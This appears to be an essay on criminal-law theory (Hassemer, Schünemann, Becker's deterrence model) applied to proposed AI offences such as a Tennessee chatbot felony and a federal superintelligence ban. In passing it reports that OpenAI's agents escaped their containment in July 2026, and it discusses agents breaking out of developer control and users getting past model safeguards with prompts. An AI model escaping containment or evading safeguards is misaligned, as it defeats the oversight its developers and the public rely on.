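Winfried Hassemer, a professor of criminal law in Frankfurt who later sat on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, published the best-known attempt at a definition in 1989. Hassemer (1991), in *Derecho penal simbólico y protección de bienes jurídicos*, the Spanish translation, begins with four types of symbolic law that earlier writers had distinguished:

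- Declarations of values. The example is abortion law, in which the legislature takes a position between a woman's self-determination and the prohibition on killing.
- Moral appeals. Environmental offences, for instance, are meant to give people in responsible positions an ecological conscience.
- Substitute or crisis laws, which Hassemer also calls alibi laws. A legislature passes them, for example against terrorism, at least to calm public fear and protest. The legal scholar Peter Noll compared them to the behaviour of animals that exhaust themselves in threatening postures because they cannot fight.
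- Compromise laws. These are general clauses that decide little but have enough content to satisfy the demand that somebody act.

The housemaid law is a compromise law. But the types overlap, and belonging to one of them is not a flaw in itself, because all criminal law is symbolic to some extent. The offence of homicide exists to punish killers, but legislators also hope that it strengthens respect for life. Hassemer therefore treats symbolism as a matter of degree. He adds that the concept only makes sense to someone who judges criminal law by its consequences. If a conviction is right simply because a court has applied a valid rule to a guilty person, it hardly matters whether the rule also prevents anything.

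Hassemer's most useful condition is that legislators' motives do not determine whether a law is symbolic. Legislators are usually silent about their intentions, often hide them, and may have no clear intention when a law is a bargain between people who want different things. Hassemer instead looks at the law's foreseeable effects. Critics of a new offence often say that its sponsor only wanted headlines. They may well be right, but on this view the law can still be effective, and a sincere politician can sponsor a symbolic one.

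Hassemer calls a criminal law symbolic, in the critical sense, when its latent functions outweigh its manifest ones, so that one should expect it to achieve something other than what its text describes. The manifest function is to govern the cases the text covers and so protect the interest behind it. Latent functions include satisfying a "need to act", calming the population and demonstrating that the state is strong. Hassemer objects that such a law is deceptive because it falsely appears effective, whether or not anybody meant to deceive.

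He estimates how far a law will be applied from the number and quality of the objective means available for applying it, but he gives no checklist. For an AI offence, the means would have to include a definition courts can use, someone able to notice a breach, obtainable evidence of the mental element, jurisdiction over the offender, and enough staff.

Hassemer's own example was Germany's offence of genocide, which dated from 1954. He thought that hardly anyone expected courts to apply it and that its significance lay in the Nazi past, though he granted that it contained real rules for deciding cases. In 1997 a court in Düsseldorf did apply it, convicting Nikola Jorgić, a Bosnian Serb, of genocide. Hassemer's forecast was reasonable in 1989, when nobody could foresee the war in Bosnia, but the case shows how uncertain such forecasts are for offences that cover rare catastrophes, as a ban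 on superintelligence would.

Another weakness of the definition is that Hassemer offers no common measure for deciding whether latent functions "outweigh" manifest ones, which requires comparing things such as public reassurance and lives saved. In practice, the assessment depends on whether the law has the means to achieve its manifest functions. If those means are plainly missing, the law is symbolic however one weighs the rest, but if they are partly present, two careful readers may disagree.

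### The costs of a symbolic offence

Hassemer thinks a law that achieves nothing is still harmful, because it benefits the legislator's image, people stop asking whether criminal law can protect the interest at stake, and the public eventually loses trust in the courts. He regards symbolic laws and endangerment offences, which require no proof of harm, as two responses to the same pressure on criminal law to prevent risks.

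Monika Frommel, a retired German professor of criminal law, makes a more practical objection in *Symbolisches Strafrecht* (2015). She argues that vague offences passed after media scandals rarely lead to convictions but often lead to investigations. The police need only a suspicion to search a home and seize computers, and if the suspicion becomes public, the person's reputation is usually ruined before any trial. Her example is a German offence of handling stolen data, which she expected prosecutors to be able to use against investigative journalists. Her essay is a polemic and gives no count of such investigations. But her worry also applies to the superintelligence bill's clause on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, because prosecutors who doubted they could win a trial on that clause could still use it to obtain a search warrant.

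She also complains that legislators who get used to new offences neglect the tools they already have, such as data protection law. This adds to the last resort principle the claim that a symbolic offence can make a milder measure less likely. It is unclear whether that happens in AI policy. The sponsors of the superintelligence ban want a regulator as well as a criminal offence, and Tennessee's legislature dropped its proposed felony and ordered a study.

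### Whether courts can strike down a deceptive law

If symbolic laws are wrong because they deceive, a constitutional court might be expected to annul them. *Symbolic Legislation Under Judicial Control* (Siehr 2016) examines this for Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court requires legal norms to be truthful (*Normenwahrheit*). Siehr considers this requirement tailored to the problem. In 2003 the court applied it to a fee that students paid to re-register at university. The state had presented the fee as payment for paperwork that cost far less, and the court would not accept other purposes to justify the fee because the legislature had not made them recognisable in the law.

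Siehr concludes that the court can enforce the requirement only partly. A judge can easily check a fee by comparing it with the cost of the service, but can't make a similar calculation for a criminal law whose stated purpose is to protect the public. In a 2004 case on preventive detention, the court declined to decide whether the legislature had tightened the law because violent crime had risen or because people felt more threatened. On this reasoning, a legislature may respond to fear, and the aim of reassuring people does not by itself make a law invalid.

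A more promising argument is based on equality. In 1991 the same court found the legislature responsible for the unequal burden of a tax on interest income, which the authorities collected mainly from people who declared it honestly. The court confined its reasoning to taxation, but Siehr cites the constitutional lawyer Brun-Otto Bryde for the view that it extends further, so that symbolic laws which catch only the honest or the unlucky are unconstitutional. An AI offence could raise this problem if it applied to everyone but the state could only ever reach companies that published their test results.

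American courts have no equivalent doctrine. They generally uphold an economic regulation if they can imagine any rational purpose for it, even one the legislature never mentioned. A defendant charged under the Sanders or Tennessee texts could argue that the wording was too vague or, in the case of a chatbot, that it restricted speech, but an argument that the law was mainly symbolic would be unlikely to succeed.

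### Laws that work through their message

A rarely enforced offence may still protect people if its message changes behaviour, so calling a law symbolic need not be an insult. Legal scholars call this influence an expressive effect. People obey many laws without thinking about punishment, and Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, doubts that fear of penalties is the typical motive.

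One version of this idea is an established German theory of punishment, positive general prevention. Its supporters hold that punishment works mainly by showing everyone else that the norm still holds, and only secondarily by frightening potential offenders. Hassemer accepts that any such theory depends on symbols, which is one reason he does not treat "symbolic" as a criticism in itself. But he says courts send this message by applying the law. He also compares a court's decision to a tiny screw in a large machine, and says people do not always know which way it turns. *Expressive Enforcement*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, likewise attributes much of a law's message to how officials enforce it.

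The Dutch scholars Bart van Klink and Willem Witteveen go further with what they call communicative legislation. They argue that the legislature should enact general clauses that express shared values, then leave citizens, experts and the people concerned to work out what the clauses require. In their view, people who take part are more likely to comply, and the legislature can draw on knowledge it lacks. Schwitters, who shares their hopes, asks why anyone should give the legislature's arguments special weight in these discussions. He answers that the weight comes from the democratic procedure and from the coercion in the background, so persuasion depends on things the theory plays down.

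The approach is appealing for AI laws because legislators know less about AI than the laboratories do. It suits a regulator that negotiates safety standards with companies, but it is a poor fit for a felony, because a clause that the parties will fill in later gives a defendant no fair notice of what is illegal.

Schwitters finds another kind of effect in Aubert's lesser-known 1954 dissertation. Aubert observed that people read laws partly as descriptions of what most others do and expect, and adjust their behaviour without much conviction. Schwitters calls these signal effects, and his main example is American smoking bans. Officials did little to enforce the bans, but non-smokers who had been reluctant to complain began to object because they now knew the majority was on their side. Unlike communicative legislation, signal effects need a clear and precise rule. They also need bystanders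 who can see when it is broken.

In *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (2004), the economist Patricia Funk tested whether a law's message has an effect apart from its penalty. Five of Switzerland's 26 cantons had fined people for not voting, usually one franc, less than a dollar. Four of them abolished the duty and the fine at different times, and Schaffhausen kept both. Using turnout in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, Funk estimated how a canton's turnout changed after abolition relative to changes elsewhere. Her regression controlled for lasting differences between cantons and for national changes in turnout from one election to the next.

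Abolition lowered turnout by six to ten percentage points. To test whether voters were just very sensitive to small fines and inconveniences, Funk looked at postal voting, which the cantons introduced gradually and which saved voters trouble worth much more than a franc. It did not raise turnout significantly. She concludes that people had been responding to the duty more than to the fine.

Turnout fell by 16 to 18 points in Aargau, by roughly 5 to 11 points in St Gallen and Thurgau, and hardly at all in Zurich. Before abolition, about 80 per cent of citizens voted in Aargau and between 40 and 50 per cent in the other three. Zurich had also raised its fine from one franc to ten, and Funk speculates that some citizens came to see the fine as a price that entitled them to stay at home.

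Four changes in the law is a small sample. Turnout in St Gallen had already dropped sharply before the canton abolished the duty to vote, and when Funk allowed each canton its own long-term trend, only the effect in Aargau remained large. She also cannot rule out that the fine, though small, helped raise turnout by reminding people of their duty every year. Her evidence for an expressive effect is therefore good for one canton and suggestive for two more.

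More recent evidence from India supports the same conclusion and concerns the adoption of a duty, which is closer to creating a new offence. The state of Karnataka made voting in village elections compulsory in 2015 and, according to ScienceBlog's *Unenforced Voting Laws Can Still Boost Turnout*, chose not to enforce the rule. The University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout* reports that turnout rose by 6.5 to 14 percentage points.

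Voting is a favourable case for the theory. Most people already believe that they ought to vote, it takes perhaps an hour, and nobody makes money by abstaining. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2010), in *Inexpressive Law*, use a mathematical model to show that new laws which run against entrenched social norms can fail to have the intended expressive effect. Funk's findings are consistent with this, since the law's message mattered most in cantons where people already obeyed. An AI company deciding whether to train a more capable model has billions of dollars at stake and competitors who may go ahead, so it would be rash to infer from a ten-point change in turnout how a law would affect that decision. Aubert surveyed Oslo businesspeople about price and rationing rules that the state had recently backed with criminal penalties. In *Kriminalisering og moralpåvirkning i den næringsrettslige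 lovgivning*, he remarked how little anyone knew about the moral effect of criminalising new fields of activity, and that is still true for AI.

### Two AI offences put to Hassemer's test

Hassemer's analysis begins with what a law promised. In the Tennessee felony, as Senator Massey filed it, two of the eight clauses, those on suicide and homicide, were meant to protect life. The interests behind the other six are harder to name, though they may be meant to protect emotional independence or the ability to tell a machine from a person. Hassemer warns that the vaguer the protected interest, the harder it is to say whether a law protects it, so any verdict on those six clauses is less certain.

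The bill's definition of training, which PPC Land (2026) reproduces, included developing a large language model while knowing that it would be used to teach an AI. The felony could therefore have applied to the firm that built an underlying model as well as the firm that sold the chatbot.

The means of enforcing the suicide clause were poor, given the trouble with "knowingly" and with training in other states, and one would expect very few convictions. The means were good for the clauses on companionship and human-like behaviour, where neither knowledge nor evidence was hard to establish.

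By Hassemer's standard, the clause about the gravest harm was the most symbolic part of the bill, and the clauses about the mildest harm were the least symbolic. "Symbolic" is therefore not a synonym for "bad", since the companionship clauses could have worked exactly as written and still been a mistake. They would also have gone against widespread habits, and Carbonara and colleagues expect a law's message to fail in that situation. If families had won the $150,000 that the bill offered them, the protection would have come from its civil part, and the felony would mainly have added blame.

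The superintelligence ban has stronger means of enforcement than its critics might expect. Its stated aim is to protect human life and people's control over their own affairs, and MeriTalk describes the new AI department as a cabinet-level agency. Besides its monitoring work, the department would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence and have an expert advisory board, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Norway's housemaid law gave maids nothing comparable. However, Congress would have to fund the agency, and without inspectors the ban would resemble the housemaid law fairly closely.

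The answer again differs between parts of the law. For the temporary pause, which has a countable threshold, the means would be adequate on paper once the agency had staff. The permanent ban on superintelligence is the weakest part because of its definition. But a lack of prosecutions would not settle whether the ban was symbolic. If the agency made companies remove dangerous capabilities early, the law would have done what it promised, and nobody would stand trial for building superintelligence.

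Foreign laboratories are a more serious problem for the ban than for the Tennessee felony. Each suicide that the felony prevented would have been a life saved, whatever chatbots did in other countries. But a single laboratory anywhere could cause the disaster that the ban is meant to prevent, so a ban that covered nine out of ten laboratories might provide much less than nine tenths of the protection of a complete ban.

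The ban is also still a bill, with no agency or powers, so it can only send a message until Congress passes it. In its report on the announcement, Axios concluded that even if the effort failed, it showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. Hassemer's concept does not fit this case well, because it concerns what a law can be expected to do once in force, and introducing bills to win an argument is an ordinary part of politics.

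If the ban did pass, its message would be most likely to influence the laboratory researchers who already support it. They are a little like the non-smokers in Schwitters's example, and a law might give them the confidence to object. They could point to a training run that exceeded the computing limit during the pause, but it would be much harder to object that a project "could lead to" superintelligence when the company's lawyers sincerely disagreed.

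## The objection to punishing risk before harm occurs

Suppose a legislature made it a crime to train an AI model with more than 10^25 computing operations without a licence. A company does so anyway. The model turns out to be harmless and the training endangered nobody, but the company and its managers are guilty. The Sanders bill comes close to this hypothetical offence, with a computing threshold for its pause and charters for AI companies afterwards. A regulator with access to training records could enforce such a law fairly well, so it need not be symbolic. Many criminal lawyers in Germany and Spain would still object that the state was punishing people for a risk that never led to harm.

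### Concrete and abstract endangerment

Most traditional crimes require harm. In a homicide case, the prosecutor must prove that somebody died and that the defendant caused the death. Endangerment offences apply before harm occurs. In a concrete endangerment offence, the prosecutor must prove that the conduct actually put someone in danger. In an abstract endangerment offence, the conduct alone is enough, because the legislature considers it dangerous in general. German law has both kinds for drunk driving. A drunk driver who nearly hits a cyclist faces up to five years in prison, while one who gets home along an empty road faces up to one year.

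Unlicensed training would be an abstract endangerment offence. Hassemer (1992), in *Rasgos y crisis del Derecho Penal moderno*, the Spanish text of a lecture, explains why legislators like this form. When an offence does not require proof of harm, the prosecutor does not have to prove causation either. The judge does not check whether the act was dangerous, because the legislature created the offence on the ground that such acts are dangerous. The defence therefore cannot dispute these points, so the company in the example could not defend itself by showing that its model was safe.

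Proving causation is a serious obstacle in AI cases. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) notes that many people have a hand in a system and that it may behave in ways none of them expected. Suppose someone downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to make a toxin. To convict the developer of homicide, a prosecutor would have to trace the death back through the user's choices to a particular mistake in the laboratory. To prove unlicensed training, the prosecutor would need only the training records and the list of licences.

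### The risk society and the growth of criminal law

Much of the objection to such offences builds on the work of the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who published *Risikogesellschaft* ("Risk Society") in 1986. Ku (2013), in *Risk Society and Symbolization of the Modern Criminal Law*, summarises Beck's thesis that industrial societies argued mainly about how to share wealth, whereas a risk society argues about how to limit and share the dangers its own industry produces. Beck chiefly meant nuclear, chemical, ecological and genetic dangers. Nobody can predict when, where or how widely these will do harm, existing rules of responsibility cannot assign the harm to anyone, and insurance cannot cover it. For instance, a food additive may make people ill only after years of use, when shops in many countries have already sold it.

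Beck expected law to be the main means of controlling these dangers, and thought it would have to be preventive. In 1999 the Spanish criminal lawyer Jesús María Silva Sánchez used Beck's account to explain why legislatures kept adding crimes, a trend he called the "expansion" of criminal law. Carrasco Jiménez (2017), in *El concepto de “expansión” del derecho penal puesto en cuestionamiento*, lists the causes that Silva Sánchez gave. They include the new risks, the fear of them, a public that identifies with victims, the declining reputation of other forms of protection, the crisis of the welfare state and a contempt for legal formalities. Silva Sánchez also blamed groups that he called "atypical managers of morality", such as environmental, feminist and consumer associations, which had begun to call for new criminal offences.

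Combined with Hassemer's account, the objection runs as follows:

1. Technology creates risks that are large and hard to trace.
2. People feel insecure and want the state to protect them.
3. Legislators respond by protecting collective interests, which they describe vaguely.
4. They punish conduct earlier, before it harms anyone.
5. To make convictions possible, they weaken the safeguards that protect defendants.
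6. The new offences protect people very little, because the state cannot enforce them properly.

Critics conclude that punishing risk before harm occurs compromises the principles of criminal law for little benefit, and that other branches of law should handle such risks.

This argument is weaker than it looks as a description of a trend. Carrasco Jiménez complains that "expansion" covers new crimes, heavier penalties for old ones, looser rules of responsibility and weaker procedural rights, with no objective criterion for when it is happening. Lawyers already used the term penal "inflation" for much the same thing. In the earlier *Observaciones críticas de tipo metodológicas y teóricas*, Carrasco Jiménez (2016) also objects that Silva Sánchez blames the political left without saying who belongs to it. AI policy supports this objection, since Republicans and Democrats have both proposed heavy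 sanctions for developers. But the vagueness of the account does not justify any particular offence, and the argument's individual steps can still be tested on unlicensed training.

### The steps applied to a training licence

The claim about technological risk fits AI better than it fits modern life in general. Schünemann, in *Consideraciones críticas sobre la situación espiritual de la ciencia jurídico-penal alemana*, attacks the "Frankfurt school" of criminal lawyers around Hassemer. He notes that ordinary life was far riskier in the early modern period, and that large industrial dangers existed in the nineteenth century. In his view, the change is that causes have become more tangled. When many factories release toxins, scientists cannot trace one resident's illness to any one of them. Harm from an AI system years after its training, through software that other people have added, would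 be at least as hard to trace. At least part of the risk is no longer conjecture, since OpenAI's agents escaped their containment in July 2026.

Public insecurity explains why legislators act, but it is a poor argument against the laws they pass. Ku argues that fear has spread well beyond Beck's examples to drugs, financial crime and terrorism, partly because the media simplify these subjects to hold attention. Carrasco Jiménez traces the problem to Beck's concept of risk. Engineers treat risk as a probability, but Beck treats it partly as a social perception, which gives a legislature no way to tell how much law is enough. Some of the fear of AI is surely of this kind, but a fear can be popular and exaggerated in the press and still be correct. Researchers at leading laboratories also support the superintelligence ban, and their worries are unlikely to come from media coverage.

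Whether the step about vague interests applies depends on what the licence is for. Hassemer's examples of vague interests are "public health" and the proper functioning of state subsidies. He accepts some collective interests, but wants legislators to define them precisely and tie them to the interests of individuals. A licence meant to prevent mass deaths easily meets that standard. One meant to protect "responsible innovation" does not, and enforcing one that protects only the licensing office's authority would punish mere disobedience.

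Schünemann thinks Hassemer misranks the interests that criminal law protects. Hassemer derives criminal law from a social contract in which citizens give up some freedom to secure everyone's remaining freedom. Schünemann argues that the contract must cover all of humanity, including future people, because otherwise those now alive could agree to enslave the next generation. The survival of the species then becomes the highest of these interests, ahead of anyone's property or freedom of action. He was writing about the environment, but his reasoning applies directly to a technology that might threaten the species. Taken alone, however, it could justify punishing almost anything remotely connected with human survival.

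The case for punishing risk early is that waiting for harm is too late. Ku describes how legislators reason that when a risk could bring down a whole social system, society will be helpless once the harm occurs, or the repairs will cost more than anyone can estimate. A catastrophe caused by AI might even leave nobody to punish. This is a good reason to act before harm, but it doesn't show which earlier acts to punish, since buying chips, hiring engineers and publishing a better training method also come before the catastrophe. The argument also supports interrupting a dangerous training run more directly than it supports imprisoning the person who started it. An inspector with the power to cut off a data centre's electricity could stop the run even if starting it weren't a crime.

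Hassemer accepts some punishment before harm occurs. The core of criminal law that he wants to keep includes some offences of grave danger, and he cites the part of the German code that begins with arson. Schünemann finds such offences as early as the Prussian code of 1794, which covered the careless storage of dangerous objects and the keeping of wild animals. Knowingly training a system likely to kill thousands would fit among these offences. But an arsonist has already started a fire, while an unlicensed model must go through several steps before it harms anyone. It must acquire a dangerous ability, it must escape or be released by its owner, and a person or the system itself must then use that ability. Each of these steps may never happen, and for most models it probably won't.

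Hassemer warns that modern offences weaken safeguards by blurring distinctions that criminal lawyers took a long time to work out, such as those between intention and carelessness or between an attempt and a completed crime. The Sanders bill blurs both distinctions in its rules on recklessness and on attempts.

Schünemann replies that an abstract endangerment offence can give a defendant more warning than a harm offence. When a careless act causes a death, the court often has to work out afterwards what a careful person would have done. A legislature that punishes the act itself has to describe it in advance. An engineer can check a planned run against the threshold, but cannot calculate how much safety testing a jury will later consider reasonable.

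### Why the critics expect little protection

Hassemer is most sceptical about enforcement. In the fields he discusses, such as environmental and economic crime, many cases stall during investigation, judges do not use the full range of penalties, a great many offences go undiscovered, and courts often try the wrong people while the guilty stay out of sight. Most German commentators, he says, blamed underused powers and asked for stronger ones. Hassemer thinks the problem is structural, because legislators have given criminal law tasks it is not made for.

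He believes the common explanation helps hide the failure. An offence that does not require proof of harm or causation looks easy to use, so a shortage of convictions seems to come from a temporary lack of staff or powers. The legislature can then add similar offences and keep claiming to solve the problem, and at that point the law has little more than symbolic functions.

Schünemann accepts much of this diagnosis for environmental law. Official permits cover most consumption of natural resources, so German criminal law mainly caught minor cases and became an alibi. A criminal ban on training AI without a licence could fail in the same way. If the companies with the most capable models all had licences, the riskiest training runs would be lawful, and the offence might catch only a university group that had miscounted its computing time. Schünemann would repair the environmental offence instead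 of abolishing it. German courts had begun to hold that a permit does not protect a polluter who got it by deception or bribery, and the legislature later wrote a similar rule into the criminal code. An AI law could likewise treat a company that hid alarming test results from the licensing office as if it had no licence.

The prospects for enforcement are in one respect better than they were for pollution, because an agency would have to watch only a few companies instead of every workshop that discharges waste. Hassemer's structural explanation is therefore less convincing for this offence within the country, but it remains plausible for training runs abroad and for anyone who splits a large run into pieces that each stay below the limit.

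### Schünemann's conditions for a legitimate offence

Schünemann doesn't want legislators to create these offences freely, and he sketches a four-step test. Legislators should first find the point at which the law can protect people effectively. In his example, when people bought from a baker they knew, who had a small, constant circle of customers, a court could connect bad bread with its seller. Now that chain stores sell food from anonymous manufacturers, German law punishes putting harmful food on the market. Large training runs are a similar point for AI, because the most capable general models have so far all come from them.

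The next step is to ask whether people have a legitimate interest in the conduct. Schünemann's example of an easy case is the German offence of publishing a false investment prospectus, since nobody needs the freedom to mislead investors. Training a large model, however, can serve medicine, translation and many other good purposes. A licence partly protects this interest, because careful companies can still train models and lose only the freedom to do so without asking. A complete ban on a category of models would need a much stronger justification.

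The offence must also be definite, and the threshold meets that requirement. The penalty must be proportionate to the wrong, and an AI offence is most likely to fail here. A false prospectus carries up to three years in prison in Germany, but the Sanders bill would allow 20 years for a breach of its pause. The greater danger makes a longer sentence reasonable for someone who knew that the system might cause a disaster, but the bill's wording would also cover a company that trained a very large weather model. A better arrangement, suggested by the German rules on drunk driving, would set a modest maximum for unlicensed training alone and a much higher one if the prosecutor also proves that the run put people in real danger.

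### A milder track, or no criminal law at all

According to Carrasco Jiménez, Silva Sánchez proposed a different compromise that divides criminal law into tracks he called "speeds". The first covers traditional crimes such as murder, for which the state may imprison people but must respect the strictest safeguards. The second covers newer economic offences, for which the rules for attributing responsibility may be looser but the penalty must be milder, which in practice means fines. Under this scheme, unlicensed training could still lead to a criminal conviction, but not to prison.

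In a second edition, Silva Sánchez added a track for threats such as terrorism and organised crime, which combines loose rules with prison. Carrasco Jiménez objects that this undermines the logic of the proposal, which was to accept weaker safeguards in exchange for milder penalties. The superintelligence ban has the same combination, since it carries a prison penalty and its reference to anything that "could lead to" superintelligence is very loose.

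Hassemer would go further and take most of these risks out of criminal law. In the lecture he suggests that the law of minor contraventions, civil law, administrative law, the market and even potential victims' own precautions could handle them better. Elsewhere he used the name *Interventionsrecht*, or "law of intervention", for a body of law between criminal and administrative law, with fewer procedural guarantees than criminal law but less severe sanctions. The AI Kill Switch Act, with its shutdown orders and civil penalties, comes fairly close to this model in practice.

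Schünemann finds the resulting priorities absurd, because theft would stay in the core of criminal law while most offences against the natural basis of human life became administrative matters. In the case of AI, a shoplifter would get a criminal record, while an executive who secretly trained a dangerous system would deal only with a regulator. A defender of Hassemer could reply that criminal blame depends on what a person did as well as on how much was at stake. That reply is convincing for a company that filed its paperwork late, but not for an executive who understood the danger and concealed the training run. It seems sensible to divide cases by the mental element, using the law of intervention for careless breaches and criminal law for deliberate and dangerous ones.

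### Permissible risk and dangerous releases

Sachoulidou weighs two answers to the problem of responsibility for AI, one of which is the doctrine of permissible risk. Societies accept cars and nuclear power stations although some accidents will happen even if everyone takes proper care, and a manufacturer who took proper care is not guilty when one does. Applied to AI, the doctrine would protect a developer who followed the current state of the art, which might include monitoring the system after sale. It would also leave some victims without redress.

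She doubts that legislators can yet set the limit of acceptable risk, because AI has not become normal in the way that cars have. She also worries about who will set the standards, because private companies help write them, may prefer cheap ones, and can later cite them as proof that they acted lawfully. A training licence puts a public official in charge of the limit, but the official must decide before the model exists, when least is known about it.

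Her other option is a new endangerment offence, such as releasing an AI system that has unlimited possibilities for learning and lacks sufficient safeguards. Release is much closer to harm than training is, because the system has already left its developer's hands, but it is also much harder to define as an offence. A court would have to decide what counts as "sufficient", and nearly all the evidence would come from experts, so the wrong itself would be what Hassemer calls the result of an expert assessment. An offence this close to harm will tend to be vague, so legislators who want a precise rule will have to punish more remote conduct.

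Sachoulidou sees the attraction of not having to prove causation, but fears that an offence that punishes risk could hold back useful learning systems and criminalise too much. She adds that national parliaments are the natural place to change criminal law in Europe, but that most EU countries don't produce AI systems and may lack the knowledge to write a good offence. She favours regulation and thinks criminal law should follow it, once legislators understand the industry. She wrote in 2024, mostly with self-driving cars and similar products in mind, so her worry about holding back innovation would carry less weight for a system that might escape its developer's control.

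### Strict liability for developers

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes further than any of these lawyers on the mental element. The paper is about AI agents that hire people online to carry out parts of a crime, which may leave everyone involved legally innocent. For most combinations of user, developer and hired worker, Krook finds that guilt is absent or depends on knowledge the person may not have. He therefore argues for strict liability offences against developers whose agents create systemic risks, which he defines as large, cumulative and irreversible harms to whole societies rather than individual users.

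He draws an analogy with the chemical industry. In the UK, a company can be guilty when its chemicals reach a river even if it neither intended the leak nor acted carelessly. This strict liability encourages vigilance, deters others and puts the risk of a disaster on the business that profits from the activity. A developer would likewise be liable for an agent that escaped its control, or for a model that helped someone make a weapon because its safeguards were inadequate.

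This removes a different part of the prosecutor's task from the one that an endangerment offence removes. The table compares the designs.

| Offence | Harm or danger to prove | Causation to prove | State of mind to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent homicide by a developer | A death | The developer's mistake caused the death | Negligence |
| Concrete endangerment | Real danger to someone | The conduct created the danger | Depends on the statute |
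| Sachoulidou's example: release without sufficient safeguards | None | None | Not specified |
| Training above the threshold without a licence | None | None | Knowledge or recklessness, if the legislature requires it |
| Krook's offence for systemic risk | A systemic risk | The risk came from the developer's agent | None |

Krook raises the main counter-argument himself. Researchers have worked on adversarial attacks for more than twenty years, but users can still get around models' safeguards with prompts. Developers don't yet know how to build a model that nobody can misuse, whereas chemical companies know how to build tanks that rarely leak. Greater vigilance wouldn't solve this problem, so the threat of punishment would mainly make companies hesitate to release a system at all. Some legislators may want that, but they could achieve it more openly by requiring a licence for release.

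The offence would also not cover the best-known incident, the escape of OpenAI's agents, which was serious but did not irreversibly harm a whole society. A definition loose enough to cover it would turn "systemic risk" into the kind of vague collective interest that Hassemer criticises.

Krook's proposal for people who use AI agents points to a fairer version of strict liability. He compares them to keepers of animals under the UK's Animals Act 1971, who are strictly liable for damage if they knew the animal was dangerous. A legislature could put the same condition on developers, making a company strictly liable only after its own tests or earlier incidents had shown that its agents tend to break out. This would bring back a mental element, but prosecutors could often prove it from internal records.

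Strict liability would add very little to an offence of unlicensed training. A company pays for its computing time and plans large runs in advance, so it can rarely claim not to have known how many operations it used, and it will always know whether it applied for a licence.

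## How the threat of punishment is supposed to deter

An offence can be fair and clearly worded and still prevent nothing. Most legislators who propose one expect it to work through deterrence, the prevention of crime by the threat of punishment. Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham developed the theory in the eighteenth century. According to the theory, people weigh a possible punishment against what they hope to gain, and the threat is stronger when punishment is more likely, more severe and quicker.

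### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave this idea its standard mathematical form. He assumed that criminals choose as everyone else does. A person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and effort would bring elsewhere, so criminals need no special motives, only different costs and benefits. In Becker's formula, the expected value of offending is

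p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is what the offence brings, in money or satisfaction, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is how much the person values each outcome. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this reduces to a simple rule: offend if the gain over the best lawful alternative exceeds p times f. The cost of a prison term is the earnings and freedom the prisoner would lose, with later years counting for less.

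If Congress sets a 20-year sentence for an AI offence and one offender in 1,000 serves it, each offender faces an expected loss of about 7 days, since 20 years is about 7,300 days. A one-year sentence that 5 per cent of offenders serve gives an expected loss of about 18 days. The shorter sentence is therefore the stronger threat, and one offender in 400 would have to serve the 20-year sentence for it to match.

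Delay widens the difference. If people discount future losses at 10 per cent a year, 20 years in prison starting today weigh about as much as nine undiscounted years. If the investigation and appeals delay the sentence until five years after the crime, the expected loss falls from 7 days to about 2. The expected loss from a one-year sentence that starts a year after the crime is still about 16 days.

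Becker's model also shows why long sentences attract legislators. Catching more offenders takes police and courts, while a longer sentence costs almost nothing until somebody serves it. Becker calculated that if offenders were indifferent to risk or disliked it, the cheapest policy would combine a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous penalty. He thought real offenders liked risk, because the evidence suggested that they responded more to the probability of punishment than to its size, which in his model implies a preference for risk. Offenders who don't like risk could respond the same way, because the last ten years of a long sentence are too distant to matter much when they decide whether to commit a crime.

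### Certainty against severity

Later reviews mostly confirm the pattern. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police but far less that it responds to harsher sentences. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, found that lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest deterrent effect. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, likewise tells policymakers in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that being caught is a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment.

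In a later essay with the same title, Nagin picks out the studies he finds most convincing. One compared Californians with two serious convictions, who risked 25 years or more for a third, with people tried for a second serious crime but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower in the group at risk of the long sentence, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases to obtain longer sentences, but researchers found no apparent effect. By contrast, in a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of a short jail term made many people pay.

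Nagin infers that the first months of a sentence deter much more than the last years. He also narrows the claim about certainty. The chance of punishment is the product of the chances at each step, so if police catch one offender in ten, prosecutors charge half of those, and courts convict half of those charged, one offender in 40 is convicted. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first step, getting caught, and does not show that mandatory prison after conviction deters anyone.

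Nagin argues that police deter most when their presence prevents a crime, a role he calls the sentinel. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, rose less. Online crime resembles fraud in this respect. Under a ban on building advanced AI, inspectors can act as sentinels by sitting in a data centre or reading the records of the company that rents out the computers.

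Even the certainty of punishment may have little effect at the levels legislators can reach. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, stresses that people respond to the risk they perceive, which may be far from the true one. When the authorities publicised a crackdown on drunk driving, offences fell, then returned to their old level as drivers learned how small the risk still was. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Tyler also cites an estimate that a risk below about 30 per cent has little or no effect. If that holds for AI offences, the 7 days and the 18 days in the earlier example both overstate the deterrent effect.

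The evidence that swift punishment deters is mixed too. Project HOPE, a Hawaiian programme, punished probation violations with immediate but short jail terms. It became a model for other courts, but later trials elsewhere had disappointing results, which Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024) set out to reassess in *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*. Nagin points out that the theory is also ambiguous, because a person may rationally want to get a prison term over with.

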